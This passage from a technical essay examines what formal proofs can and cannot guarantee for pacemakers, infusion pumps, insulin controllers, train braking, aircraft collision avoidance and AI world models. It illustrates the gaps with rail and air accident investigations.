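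Long service lives make the cost easier to justify. SACEM had been running for 26 years when Bonvoisin wrote about it, with no unsafe behaviour detected. Alstom and Siemens reuse their B models from one line to the next. The first use of PERF on a product costs about as much as conventional validation, according to Bonvoisin, but checking a later change costs much less because the tools can rerun most of the proof.

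Standards have also encouraged railways to use proof. EN 50128, the European standard for railway software, highly recommends formal methods at its two highest safety levels, although it lets suppliers rely on testing instead. (EN 50716 succeeded it in 2023.) The most demanding target at those levels is one dangerous failure in a billion hours. Line 14's original fleet of 17 trains would have had to run day and night for about 6,700 years to reach a billion hours, so no operator could demonstrate that rate by running trains and waiting for failures.

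## Can a medical device be verified when the plant is a human body?

The human body is harder to model than a railway, where engineers can measure the slopes and test the brakes. A doctor has no data sheet for a patient, whose response to a drug may also change from day to day. Physiologists write differential equations for the body, but they fit the constants to measurements, and the constants vary between people. Whether this undermines a proof depends on how much the specification involves the patient's physiology, and a pacemaker's most basic requirement involves almost none of it.

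### The timing cycle of a pacemaker

A heartbeat starts with an electrical signal in the atria, the heart's upper chambers. A moment later, the signal reaches the ventricles, the lower chambers, which pump the blood out. If the signal comes too rarely or doesn't get through, the heart beats too slowly. A dual-chamber pacemaker has a wire in an atrium and another in a ventricle. It senses natural beats through these wires and can trigger a beat with an electrical pulse, which is called pacing.

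Boston Scientific's *PACEMAKER System Specification* (2007) describes an older device, and the manufacturer released it so that researchers could try their verification methods on it. According to *The Pacemaker Challenge*, it consists of 35 pages of ordinary English and tables. In 2012, Jiang, Pajic and colleagues, in *Modeling and Verification of a Dual Chamber Implantable Pacemaker*, turned such descriptions into a model with five timers:

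| Timer | Milliseconds | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lower rate interval | 1,000 | Let no more time than this pass between ventricular beats |
| Atrioventricular interval | 150 | Pace the ventricle if it hasn't beaten this long after an atrial beat |
| Upper rate interval | 400 | Don't pace the ventricle sooner than this after its last beat |
| Atrial refractory period | 100 | Don't respond to atrial signals this soon after a ventricular beat |
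| Ventricular refractory period | 150 | Ignore ventricular signals this soon after a ventricular beat |

The first rule requires a heart rate of at least 60 beats per minute, so ventricular beats can be at most 1,000 milliseconds apart. Suppose the ventricle has just beaten. If the pacemaker senses an atrial beat s milliseconds later, where s is at most 850, it paces the ventricle at s + 150 milliseconds or at 400, whichever is later, unless the ventricle beats by itself first. Both times are at most 1,000. If no atrial beat has come by 850 milliseconds, the pacemaker paces the atrium then and the ventricle at 1,000.

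Jiang and colleagues checked this property with UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata, which are hybrid automata whose only continuous variables are clocks. They modeled the heart as a pair of generators that can send an atrial or ventricular signal after any delay from zero to infinity. This model includes the timing of every real heart, healthy or not, so the result applies to every patient and needs no fitted constants.

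The property concerns electrical events, though. If a wire slips out of place, the pacemaker's pulses may no longer make the ventricle contract. The pacemaker may also send no pulses if it mistakes electrical noise for heartbeats. In both cases, the intervals between recorded events would still satisfy the rule.

Doctors also adjust the timers for each patient, but the first study checked only one group of settings. In a longer paper, *Closed-loop Verification of Medical Devices with Model Abstraction and Refinement*, Jiang, Pajic and colleagues checked their properties for all 8,000 combinations.

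### Building a pacemaker by refinement

Dominique Méry and Neeraj Kumar Singh answered the same challenge with Event-B, which is related to the B method and which engineers used for New York's line 7. *Reliability and Safety of Critical Device Software Systems* (Singh, 2011) starts with a model that paces at regular intervals. Three refinements add sensing thresholds, an optional longer wait that gives the heart more chance to beat by itself, and a motion sensor that raises the rate during exercise.

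In the first model for a single chamber, a counter goes up by one every millisecond until it reaches the chosen pacing interval. The pacemaker then sends a pulse and records the count. One invariant requires the recorded count to lie between the upper and lower rate intervals. It holds because the pacing interval must lie between them, and the pacemaker can send a pulse only when the counter equals the pacing interval. Like the proof for the train, this one covers all the permitted settings at once.

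The complete pacemaker, with versions for one and two wires, produced 892 proof obligations, and all but 47 were proved automatically. But Singh also used ProB, a tool that explores a model's possible behaviours, and found a serious fault that the invariants didn't rule out. In two of the models, the counter didn't restart properly, and the pacemaker eventually stopped sensing and pacing. This didn't violate any invariant, because nothing changes in a model that has stopped. Stopping is the safe response for a train, but a patient who depends on a pacemaker may die if it stops.

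When Singh added a model of the heart, the number of proof obligations rose to 3,049, and 902 of them needed a person's help. Singh attributes the extra obligations mainly to variables the two models share, such as the clock. Cardiologists also watched an animation of the pacemaker model that used recorded heart signals. They noticed unexpected behaviour, and Singh corrected the model.

### A hazard that needs both the heart and the pacemaker

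A pacemaker can satisfy all its timing rules and still make a healthy heart race, a fault called pacemaker-mediated tachycardia. One form, an endless loop, begins when the ventricle beats early and the signal travels backwards to the atrium. Suppose this takes 180 milliseconds. The pacemaker can't distinguish the returning signal from a natural atrial beat, so it prepares to pace the ventricle 150 milliseconds later, which is 330 milliseconds after the early beat. The upper rate rule delays the pacing until 400 milliseconds after that beat. The signal from the paced beat then travels backwards too, and the cycle repeats at 150 beats per minute, even if the patient is asleep.

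Each pulse is a correct response to the signal before it, and every interval lies between 400 and 1,000 milliseconds. Neither a test of the pacemaker alone nor a proof of its two rate limits would reveal the problem.

UPPAAL didn't find the loop at first either. Jiang and colleagues had restricted the random heart to healthy rates so that any racing had to come from the pacemaker. But this heart had no path for signals to travel backwards, so the loop could not occur. When they added such a path, UPPAAL found the loop. The most permissive heart model does allow the pattern, but the pattern could also come from a heart that is racing by itself, so the result doesn't show that the pacemaker is at fault.

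Manufacturers' software detects the loop as a run of paced ventricular beats at the upper rate limit, each followed by an atrial signal after the same delay. It then extends the atrial refractory period to 500 milliseconds for one beat. In our example, the pacemaker ignores the signal at 180 and the loop ends. Jiang and colleagues verified in their model that this breaks the loop and that both rate limits still hold.

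Unlike the proof for the lower rate limit, this proof depends on the patient. The real software compares each delay with earlier ones, but UPPAAL can't store past clock readings, so the model instead counts delays between 150 and 200 milliseconds. If a patient's signals take 230 milliseconds to travel backwards, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the pacemaker will end the loop. The real software might end it, because it adapts to the patient. Even so, according to Boston Scientific's specification, some pacing modes may be unsuitable for patients with slow backward conduction if adjusting the settings can't control the resulting tachycardia.

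Another safety feature broke a property that Jiang and colleagues had already proved. A pacemaker that follows abnormally fast atrial beats would drive the ventricles too fast, so this feature temporarily switches it to a mode that ignores the atrial rate. When the pacemaker switches back, a timer that starts with an atrial beat determines when the next ventricular pulse comes. If that atrial beat comes 990 milliseconds after the last ventricular beat, the pulse comes at 1,140 milliseconds, which violates the lower rate limit.

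The pacemaker could also fail to switch modes. It can't detect atrial signals in the first 50 milliseconds after a ventricular beat. If the atria beat every 200 milliseconds and the pacemaker misses one signal, it measures an interval of 400 milliseconds, which it counts as slow because the threshold is 350 milliseconds. Enough missed signals can keep it in the wrong mode indefinitely.

Jiang and colleagues point out that a real pacemaker may have neither fault, since they worked from published descriptions and did not have the manufacturer's code. Boston Scientific's specification requires these mode switches to coincide with a ventricular beat, which would prevent the late pulse in the counterexample. To check such cases on real devices, the group also put its heart model on a chip and connected it to a pacemaker. *Cyber-Physical Modeling of Implantable Cardiac Medical Devices*, by Jiang,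 Pajic and Mangharam, describes this as testing with the patient in the loop.

### Infusion pumps

Infusion pumps deliver drugs or nutrients at a programmed rate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving them from 2005 to 2009, according to its *White Paper* (2010). Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010) reports more than 500 deaths among these events. An adverse event report doesn't establish that the pump was at fault, and FDA acknowledged that user error may have caused some events. Manufacturers also carried out 87 recalls. Fourteen were in Class I, meaning that using the device has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death, and 70 were in the less serious Class II.

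The FDA listed software defects among the most common types of problem, along with confusing interfaces and mechanical or electrical failures, but gave no percentage for any of them. For medical devices in general, Jiang and colleagues cite data showing that software accounted for 10 per cent of the causes of recalls in 1996 and 21 per cent in 2006. They also report that software defects caused at least six of the 23 Class I recalls in the first half of 2010.

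One pump sometimes registered a single press of the zero key as two, a fault called "key bounce". A nurse who entered 10 millilitres per hour could have set the pump to 100. A proof that the pump always infuses at the registered rate would not have prevented this.

The FDA responded in 2010 with an initiative that included verification research. In the Generic Infusion Pump project, the agency and outside researchers developed an open model of pump software and safety requirements that manufacturers could adapt for their own products. One version describes a pump for patient-controlled analgesia, which gives an extra dose of painkiller when the patient presses a button.

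BaekGyu Kim and colleagues turned this version into a working prototype in 2011. They translated the FDA's model into timed automata, checked it against the safety requirements in UPPAAL, generated code from it and ran the code on a real pump. As with DAIDALUS, testing was the only evidence that the code matched the verified model.

This work verifies that the pump follows its settings, for example by refusing an extra dose that comes too soon. It needs almost no model of the patient, but it can't show that the settings are right. An opioid dose that relieves one patient's pain may stop another's breathing. David Arney, Miroslav Pajic and colleagues therefore studied a system in 2010 that also monitors the patient and stops the pump at signs of trouble. Its safety depends on the patient's physiology, because the drug already in the body continues to act after the pump stops. The system must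 stop the pump early enough to allow for this remaining effect, which varies from patient to patient.

### Proving insulin delivery safe for a range of patients

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated delivery system measures glucose under the skin, typically every five minutes, and adjusts the rate of an insulin pump. Too much insulin can make a patient unconscious within hours. The pump can't remove insulin it has delivered, and a dose keeps acting for several hours, so the controller has to stop delivery long before glucose is dangerously low.

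The best-known simple model of the body's response is the "minimal model", which Richard Bergman, Claudio Cobelli and colleagues published in 1979:

- G′ = −p₁(G − G₀) − XG
- X′ = −p₂X + p₃(I − I₀)

G is the glucose level and I the insulin level in the blood. X is insulin's effect on the body, which lags behind I. The patient is in balance at the levels G₀ and I₀. To fit the model, researchers inject glucose into a vein and take blood samples for about three hours. A program then finds the values of p₁, p₂ and p₃ that best reproduce the glucose measurements. The ratio p₃/p₂ is the patient's insulin sensitivity.

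A barrier argument, like the one for the thermostat, can cover many patients at once. Take p₁ = 0.02 per minute and G₀ = 120 mg/dl, and suppose the controller never lets insulin rise more than 20 units above I₀. If X starts at zero, it can't exceed 20 times the patient's sensitivity. For a sensitivity of 0.0005, that is 0.01. Doctors usually count glucose below 70 mg/dl as too low. At exactly 70, the first equation becomes

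G′ = 0.02 × 50 − 70X = 1 − 70X.

This is positive whenever X is below 0.0143, so glucose can't fall below 70. The proof holds for this patient and for anyone with the same p₁ and G₀ who is up to 1.4 times as sensitive.

The theorem doesn't cover patients outside that range, and their outcomes in the model vary widely. If insulin stays at its limit, glucose settles at 69 mg/dl in someone 1.5 times as sensitive to insulin, which is barely too low, and at 48 mg/dl in someone three times as sensitive, which is dangerous. A patient can also move out of the range, since exercise raises insulin sensitivity and illness often lowers it. The controller would have to detect such a change while running.

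Realistic models also have to describe meals and the slow absorption of insulin from under the skin. Chiara Dalla Man and colleagues published a widely used one in 2007, with constants fitted to data from 204 healthy volunteers. In 2017, Xin Chen, Souradeep Dutta and Sriram Sankaranarayanan simplified this model to at most nine state variables. They combined it with a controller that switches between preset insulin rates, and used reachability analysis to verify that glucose stays within a safe range overnight. The controller makes 144 decisions over the 12-hour night, and each can split the reachable set, so they had to find ways to merge the pieces.

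Including more patients makes verification harder. If a model has 30 uncertain constants, the box of their possible values has about a billion corners. The box also includes combinations that no real person has, such as a toddler's blood volume with an adult's insulin dose. The proof may fail because of these combinations even if the controller is safe for every real patient. Narrower ranges avoid this but may exclude some real patients.

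In 2018, Taisa Kushner and colleagues used data from 50 patients to build a separate model for each one, rather than a general model of physiology. They included ranges to allow for prediction errors and analysed five hours of automated control. They concluded that changing the controller's settings could improve control for 82 per cent of the patients. The error ranges come from past data, so a night unlike any recorded may fall outside them.

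Searching for failures is easier than proving that none exist. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues connected the unmodified software of an overnight controller, then in clinical trials, to simulated patients. They searched for conditions that would violate the controller's requirements, found some, and proposed changes to the software.

### What regulators accept as evidence

The FDA doesn't require a formal proof for any of these devices. For infusion pumps, its guidance recommends a safety assurance case, a structured argument that links each hazard to the measures against it and the evidence that those measures work. A proof can be part of that evidence, alongside tests and an analysis of how nurses use the pump.

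FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* reports on a pilot with 30 submissions between 2010 and 2012. Manufacturers took longer to answer the agency's questions, but more pumps received clearance and fewer manufacturers withdrew their applications. FDA's review time didn't change significantly. These results don't show whether the pumps harmed fewer patients. The agency also inspected all 20 registered manufacturers and reported that inspection results had improved over time.

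For insulin delivery, regulators accept mathematical models, but mainly for simulation. In 2008, the FDA agreed that tests on a simulator from the Universities of Virginia and Padua could replace animal trials. The simulator had 300 virtual patients, each with different constants. Success on all 300 is weaker than a proof that the controller works for every value of those constants in a range, but the virtual patients are meant to resemble real ones.

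Tests on people are still necessary. The FDA's 2019 rules for interoperable insulin controllers require clinical data that represent the intended users. In 2016, the agency approved Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first system that automatically adjusts background insulin, after considering a trial in which 123 people used it for three months. None had severe hypoglycaemia, but zero cases among 123 people is compatible with a risk of up to about 2.4 per cent per three months.

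The FDA also warned that the system was unsafe for children under seven and for anyone who needed less than eight units of insulin a day. A doctor can easily check both of these conditions, unlike p₂ and p₃, before prescribing the system.

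## Why can a model built on physical law be trusted, and what do AI world models have instead?

A braking train's equations, unlike a diabetic patient's, have only one constant, the braking rate b, and engineers can measure it on a test track. The equations are z′ = v and v′ = −b. The first defines speed, and the second is Newton's second law for a constant braking force.

Physicists have tested Newton's law on falling stones, planets and spacecraft, so engineers don't need railway data to trust it. Physicists also know where it stops being accurate. At 50 m/s, the correction from relativity is about one part in 70 trillion, which an engineer can ignore. Because the model has few variables, an engineer can work out how much a measurement error matters. If the braking deceleration b is between 0.45 and 0.5 m/s², a train moving at 50 m/s needs between 2,500 and 2,778 metres to stop.

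Newton's law also holds whatever the controller does. A new controller may brake at moments when no train has braked before, and the law is just as accurate then. A model fitted to data may be accurate only in situations like those in the data.

### What the law leaves to measurement

Newton's second law relates force to acceleration, but it doesn't determine the force. A train's braking force depends on its brakes and on the grip between its wheels and the rails. On level track, the braking rate can't exceed the coefficient of friction times 9.8 m/s², so a train that brakes at 0.5 m/s² needs a coefficient of at least 0.05. Dry rails provide several times that, but rails covered in wet, crushed leaves may provide less.

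Suppose the train can brake at only 0.4 m/s², while its controller assumes 0.5. It is moving at 50 m/s and begins to brake 2,500 metres from its limit, which is the last moment that the earlier proof allows. Its speed v at the limit is given by

v² = 50² − 2 × 0.4 × 2,500 = 500.

The train passes the limit at about 22 m/s, or 80 km/h, and stops 625 metres beyond it. The theorem is still true, because it covers only trains that brake at b. With a fifth less braking, the train reaches the limit with a fifth of the kinetic energy it had when braking began, and so 45 per cent of the speed. Even a shortfall of one per cent leaves it moving at 5 m/s at the limit.

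Poor grip between wheels and rails contributed to a train collision in Wales in October 2024. According to the official investigation, RAIB's *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig* (2026), a train passed its authorised stopping position and entered a single line that an approaching train occupied. The grip was low, though not exceptionally so for that area in October. RAIB also lists among the factors the train's two sanding systems, which could have helped. The line uses ETCS, which brakes a train automatically if the driver does nothing, but brakes can't stop a sliding train, as RAIL's *How the Mid Wales train collision has all the hallmarks of autumn* (2024) points out.

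ETCS does allow for variation in braking. Its onboard computer uses a mathematical model to predict how the train will slow down, as the European Union Agency for Railways explains in *Braking curves*. The agency's braking-curve tool accepts a nationally set confidence value for the emergency brake, and its 2022 documentation also lists areas of reduced adhesion as an input. Meyer, Chavagnat and Bourgeteau (2011), in *Computation of the safe emergency braking deceleration for trains operated by ETCS/ERTMS*, used random simulations to find a braking rate that meets a safety target. The b in a real train's computer can therefore be a statistical estimate. If b is too high for one emergency stop in a million, the proof doesn't apply to that stop.

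### Replacing a number with a set

Engineers can make a model less dependent on exact values by proving safety for a range of parameters. If they know only that b is at least 0.4, the controller has to start braking 3,125 metres before the limit. They can also add a disturbance term, as Platzer and Quesel did, or treat an unknown choice as nondeterministic, as in the ACAS X games. Each method replaces a single prediction with a set of possibilities, but somebody still has to decide how large the set should be.

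Conformance testing uses measurements to decide this. A model is reachset-conformant to a real system if, for every permitted starting state and input, the model's reachable set at each time step contains every output the real system could produce. If the model's reachable set avoids the unsafe region, so does the real system. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes this condition as necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from a model to a real system. However, a finite number of measurements cannot prove that the condition holds beyond those samples.

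Most fitted models don't meet it. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) explains that engineers usually fit models to minimise the average error, which places no limit on individual errors. Suppose five test stops give braking rates of 0.52, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.43 m/s². A model that uses the average, 0.49, predicts that a train moving at 50 m/s will stop in 2,551 metres, but at the weakest rate the train needs 2,907. A model that conforms to these measurements must include the whole range from 0.43 to 0.52.

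A sixth stop might be weaker still. If conditions stay the same, each of the six stops is equally likely to be the weakest, so the chance is one in six. More generally, if engineers fit d limits to n tests, the average probability that the model covers a new test is at least

1 − d/(n + 1).

Guaranteeing 99.9 per cent coverage for a single lower limit on b takes 999 stops. Lützow and colleagues also give a stronger guarantee that doesn't average over lucky and unlucky choices of tests. For a pendulum with five fitted limits, 500 recordings guarantee 95 per cent coverage, with less than a one-in-a-million chance that the recordings were misleading. Guaranteeing 98 per cent coverage takes about 1,160 recordings.

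These figures hold only if the model is later used in conditions like those in the tests. For example, a thousand test stops in July don't guarantee that the model will be accurate for leaf-covered rails in October.

In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) tested the method on a car brake. They recorded eight stops at different brake temperatures, including one with a wet surface and one after corrosion. One ordinary model fitted to six of the stops had a mean-square error in brake pressure more than seven times that of any model fitted to a single stop. They then let the model's constants vary within ranges just wide enough to cover the six recordings, and the resulting sets also contained the other two stops. But with six tests and six ranges to fit, the formula above guarantees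 only 14 per cent coverage, and they acknowledge that a useful guarantee would need considerably more tests.

The same experiment shows what physical equations contribute. When the group replaced its equations for the brake's hydraulics with a small neural network, the sets had to be wider to cover the recordings. The network also had 18 ranges to fit with only eight tests. With those numbers, the formula gives a negative result, which means no guarantee.

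Changes to the system can also invalidate a conformant model. When the group doubled a setting in the pressure controller, the pressure rose faster than the model allowed, so they had to enlarge its sets. However, they proved that connecting conformant models of a system's parts gives a conformant model of the whole, so a manufacturer can test the parts separately.

### Six levels of world model

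The grades that Dalrymple and colleagues give to world models run from 0 to 5:

| Level | World model | Reason to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Assumptions remain hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A learned black-box simulator | Its record of predictions |
| 2 | A learned system that generates probabilistic causal models | It gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed |
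| 3 | Probabilistic causal models, possibly written with AI | Human experts have audited them fully |
| 4 | Sound abstractions of physical laws | A formal proof connects them to the laws |
| 5 | None | The specification holds in every possible world |

The difference between levels 1 and 2 matters when the data fit several theories. Summer braking tests fit both the theory that a train always brakes at 0.5 m/s² and the theory that it brakes at 0.5 m/s² on dry rails but 0.3 m/s² on leaves. A black-box simulator may settle on the first theory. A system at level 2 could keep both and give each a probability, and a verifier could then require the train to be safe under both. Dalrymple and colleagues note that calculating such probabilities exactly is usually intractable, so neural networks or random sampling would have to approximate them.

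At level 4, a sound abstraction is a simplified model in which each state represents many real ones. Whatever the real system does next, the simplified model must allow a matching step. This resembles conformance, but requires a proof instead of measurements. For the thermostat, someone would have to start with roughly 10²⁷ air molecules and prove that the room's temperature always follows the simple equation, within some margin. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that this would take immense computation, and suggest working in layers, as scientists do when they treat fluids as molecules and molecules as atoms.

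They place hand-written models, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. That seems too high, because nobody has derived a train's braking rate from fundamental physics. Level 3 describes the train's model better, since experts have checked its equations and its constants come from measurement.

Dalrymple and colleagues also concede that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on the state of human cells, which people can't derive from physical laws alone. They have to infer it from data and allow for what they don't know. This problem affects the paper's example of an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA. A train's initial state is a position and a speed, which its sensors measure, whereas a human cell contains around a hundred trillion atoms, and cells differ from person to person.

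One proposal is to model human behaviour nondeterministically, with a set of possible behaviours for each person. This avoids having to predict what people will do, but a very wide set can make useful claims impossible to prove. For example, if the model allows anyone to step onto the track at any moment, no moving train can be proved safe. Metro operators can exclude that behaviour with platform doors, but an AI that gives advice to the public has no equivalent way to restrict what people do.

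A system can also mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of society. But if a safety claim depends on both models, a proof about the sensors can't make up for an error in the model of society.

### What the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ requires

In Dalrymple and colleagues' lower bound on the probability of staying safe, ε is the maximum chance of a modelling error at each step. With ε = 0.0001 and 10,000 steps, the bound is about 0.37. An AI that acts once a second takes 10,000 steps in less than three hours. To guarantee a 99 per cent chance of staying safe, ε can be at most about one in a million over that time and about one in three billion over a year.

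Testing can't realistically establish that ε is below one in three billion, the figure for a year. If a model makes no errors in N independent steps, we can be 95 per cent confident that ε is below about 3/N. Getting that bound below one in three billion takes more than nine billion steps, or about 300 years at one step per second.

The bound is pessimistic because it treats every modelling error as a disaster, when many are harmless. But it holds only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the errors might be spread so that each run contains exactly one. The guarantee is then only 1 − nε, which is zero in the example above.

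ε must also hold for the policy the AI actually follows. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* gives the example of a delivery robot that trains in a warehouse's main corridor, then discovers a rarely used shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the training data include no forklifts there. Suppose the model is always right about the corridor but wrong about one shortcut trip in ten. If the robot took the shortcut on one trip in 1,000 during training, the average error was one in 10,000 trips. Once it always takes the shortcut, the error rises to one in ten, and the bound for 50 trips is about half a per cent.

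Planning makes such changes likely. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. If a hundred routes are equally risky and a model's risk estimates contain random errors, a planner that picks the route with the lowest estimate will almost always pick one whose risk is underestimated. A more capable AI may be better at finding such errors. Newton's law doesn't have this problem, because choosing a different place to brake doesn't make the law less accurate.

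### Models that AI writes or learns

AI can write models as equations, which people can read and provers can use. *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 20 challenging undergraduate problems about motion. A language model translated each problem from English into a model in differential game logic, the logic used for the ACAS X games. KeYmaera X checked the syntax, and a second program tested whether the resulting model gave the known answer.

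With solved examples in the prompt and five attempts per problem, OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 70 per cent of the problems, GPT-4.1 on 45 per cent and GPT-4o on 20 per cent. o3's best attempts at the other six problems may have been correct, but were too complex for the checker. Today's models are much stronger than o3, so these figures probably understate what AI can do now.

One of their examples shows how subtle the mistakes can be. A point covers half its distance at one speed, then spends half the remaining time at a second speed and half at a third, and the task is to find its average speed. One version of the model allowed each phase to last zero seconds. In that case the point never moved, so any average speed counted as correct. The checker caught this mistake. The corrected model still didn't match the textbook's answer, which relied on unstated assumptions, such as that the distance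 isn't zero.

The checker could do this only because it had the correct answers. An engineer modeling a new machine has no such answers, and five attempts may produce five different models. Kabra and colleagues point out that engineers can instead compare a model's predictions with measurements from test runs. AI-written equations can therefore undergo conformance testing, with the same limits on what a finite number of tests can show.

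Other world models are neural networks that learn to predict what happens after an action. Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that predictive accuracy alone doesn't show that such models are safe. A physics simulator can come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid, while a learned simulator depends on its data and on how well it generalises. Many learned models also compress what they observe and may discard information about a hazard. For example, a model that predicts a street scene almost perfectly but omits a cyclist behind a van has a small average error but could cause a collision.

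Wang and colleagues therefore call an error "decision critical" if it changes a decision that matters for safety, such as which plan the system ranks as safest. They distinguish evidence about a model's predictions, the plans based on them, the resulting behaviour and long-term operation. Good results at one level don't guarantee good results at the others, and they report that few studies cover every step from prediction to consequence.

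*Foundation World Models* describes research on measuring how far a learned model's transitions and rewards differ from the real ones. Current estimates are conservative and often assume that the data distribution stays fixed or that the system has explored every state. The paper proposes updating the estimates as the system learns, so that a verifier could withhold certification from the warehouse shortcut. Nobody has built the complete system yet.

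### What would bound a learned model's error?

A safety proof that uses a learned model needs a specified region of states and actions, a bound on the model's error throughout that region, and a reason to believe that the chosen policy stays inside the region. A low average error on test data doesn't provide any of these.

The limit also has to cover many steps in a row. Suppose each prediction may be wrong by up to δ, and the system reduces existing errors by a tenth at each step. The total error never exceeds 10δ. If the system instead increases existing errors by a tenth at each step, the total can reach about 1,160δ after 50 steps. Weather behaves more like this second system, while a heated room behaves like the first, since rooms that start at different temperatures drift towards the same temperature.

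Developers can obtain a limit by fixing the policy first, running it many times and widening the model's predictions until they cover the results, as in the brake experiment. This gives a probability for that policy in those conditions. If they retrain the AI, they have to collect new data, and the test runs may be dangerous.

Engineers can also use a limit on how quickly the real system's behaviour changes. Suppose a neural network predicts a train's braking rate from its speed. Engineers measure the real rate at every 5 m/s from 5 to 50, and know that it changes by at most 0.01 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed. Every speed between 2.5 and 50 m/s is within 2.5 m/s of a measurement, so the real rate there is within 0.025 m/s² of a measured one. They can then use the ten measurements to calculate the network's largest possible error over that range.

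However, the number of tests grows quickly with the number of variables. If the braking rate depended on ten variables, such as speed, load, temperature and moisture, testing every combination of ten values of each would require ten billion tests. The limit of 0.01 must also come from outside the data, because ten measurements can't rule out a sudden drop between two of them. Physics and materials tests might provide such a limit for a brake, but nobody has one for how people respond to an AI's advice.

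## Which failures in service does a proof leave open?

Even a reliable bound on a model's error would leave other ways for a verified system to fail. The train's theorem, init → [(ctrl; plant)∗] safe, helps to find them, because each part of the formula describes something that may differ in reality:

| Part of the claim | What can go wrong | Example for the train |
|---|---|---|
| plant | The equations leave out something that matters | Brakes work less well on wet leaves |
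| init and the constants | An assumption stops being true in operation | The controller takes three seconds to react instead of one |
| safe | The property leaves out a danger | The train stops before m but speeds over a level crossing |
| ctrl | The running code or its data differ from the verified version | The computer receives the wrong m |
| The proof itself | The tool accepts a false theorem | A solver makes an arithmetic mistake |

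In the first four cases, the theorem is still true. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than 30 verified systems in use. It doesn't call any of them "bug-free", for reasons like these.

The four incidents below illustrate the first four gaps. None of the systems involved is known to have had a proof of the relevant property, so the incidents don't show how often these gaps cause failures in verified systems.

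### A braking model that ignored the rails

In October 2024, two trains collided near Talerddig in Wales, partly because of poor grip on the rails. One train should have waited in a passing loop but ran about 1,080 metres too far, and a passenger died. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) lists a mismatch between two safety models as a possible underlying factor. The signalling model assumed that trains would brake at a predictable rate whatever the grip, but on a typical autumn morning this type of train needed to drop sand on the rails to brake reliably at that rate.

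The signalling engineers knew about poor grip. Network Rail's 2010 document on braking for the line explains that allowing for every level of grip would make the system too cautious in normal operation, so drivers would have to adapt when grip was very low. The braking figures came from a standard for "normal" grip, which the standards of the time didn't define. RAIB considers that normal grip should include a coefficient of friction as low as 0.05, which trains can meet on an ordinary autumn morning.

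Because ETCS supervises a train's speed continuously, the rules allowed shorter safety margins beyond the stopping points and didn't require a detailed assessment of overruns. This made the sanders more important, but RAIB found no evidence that any of the companies directly involved had recognised this. The train's automatic sander didn't work, probably because of electrical faults, and the driver didn't use the manual one. Staff routinely checked the automatic sander by pressing a test button, which could release sand even when a fault would stop the sander from working in service. RAIB's tests indicate that working sanders would have prevented the accident.

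Beyond the loop, the track ran steeply downhill and had exceptionally poor grip, and the train didn't slow down even with its brakes on. On a downhill slope of two per cent, for example, braking with a wheel-rail friction coefficient of 0.02 only balances the pull of gravity. The braking rate b is then zero, and the train can't stop. A proof in dL would have required the engineers to assume a positive b, but it couldn't have shown that this assumption depended on a working sander.

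### A crew that followed the controller

The ACAS X theorems assume that pilots follow the system's advice. Over Überlingen in 2002, ACAS X's predecessor, TCAS, told one crew to climb and another to descend, which would have moved the aircraft apart. But the first crew obeyed an air traffic controller who told them to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people.

No proof about TCAS covered this situation. The hybrid games of Cleaveland and colleagues could cover it from the second crew's point of view, because those games allow the intruder to manoeuvre. But the winning strategy may require the second crew to descend faster than the TCAS advisory requires, and they would have no reason to do so if they expected the other aircraft to climb.

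Airlines can make the assumption more reliable through training. PSA Airlines, for example, trained its pilots to follow TCAS's instructions even if a controller contradicted them. On 29 January 2025, however, TCAS gave a PSA crew no instruction to follow.

### Advice that never came

That evening, the PSA airliner collided with a US Army helicopter while approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

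TCAS gives two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory warns that another aircraft is close, while a resolution advisory tells the pilot how to avoid it. TCAS withholds resolution advisories below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending and below 1,100 feet when it is climbing (Wagner, 2026, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*). The designers of TCAS chose these limits to reduce nuisance alerts.

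The crew were at about 450 feet when they heard "Traffic, traffic", about 20 seconds before the collision. Their training told them not to manoeuvre in response to a traffic advisory alone, and they were busy lining up with the runway. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) that TCAS operated as designed but was ineffective. Many of the PSA pilots interviewed didn't know the height below which TCAS gives no instructions.

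If someone had proved that every resolution advisory from TCAS is safe to follow, the theorem would have held throughout this flight, because TCAS issued none. Similarly, a train that never moves satisfies its safety property. The specification in the ACAS X proofs is better because it also limits when the system may issue no advisory, but Jeannin and colleagues' comparison left out the adjustments that ACAS X makes near the ground.

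ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, has the same height limits as TCAS. When the NTSB simulated the accident with ACAS Xa, the system issued the traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier but still issued no resolution advisory. Lowering the limit to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near mid-air collision by more than 90 per cent. Adding ACAS Xr, a helicopter version still in development, to the simulated helicopter reduced the risk by more than half, even with the airliner's limits unchanged.

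These simulations cover one encounter, so they don't show how many nuisance alerts a lower limit would cause elsewhere. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new and existing aircraft that must carry TCAS and study whether the limits could safely be lower.

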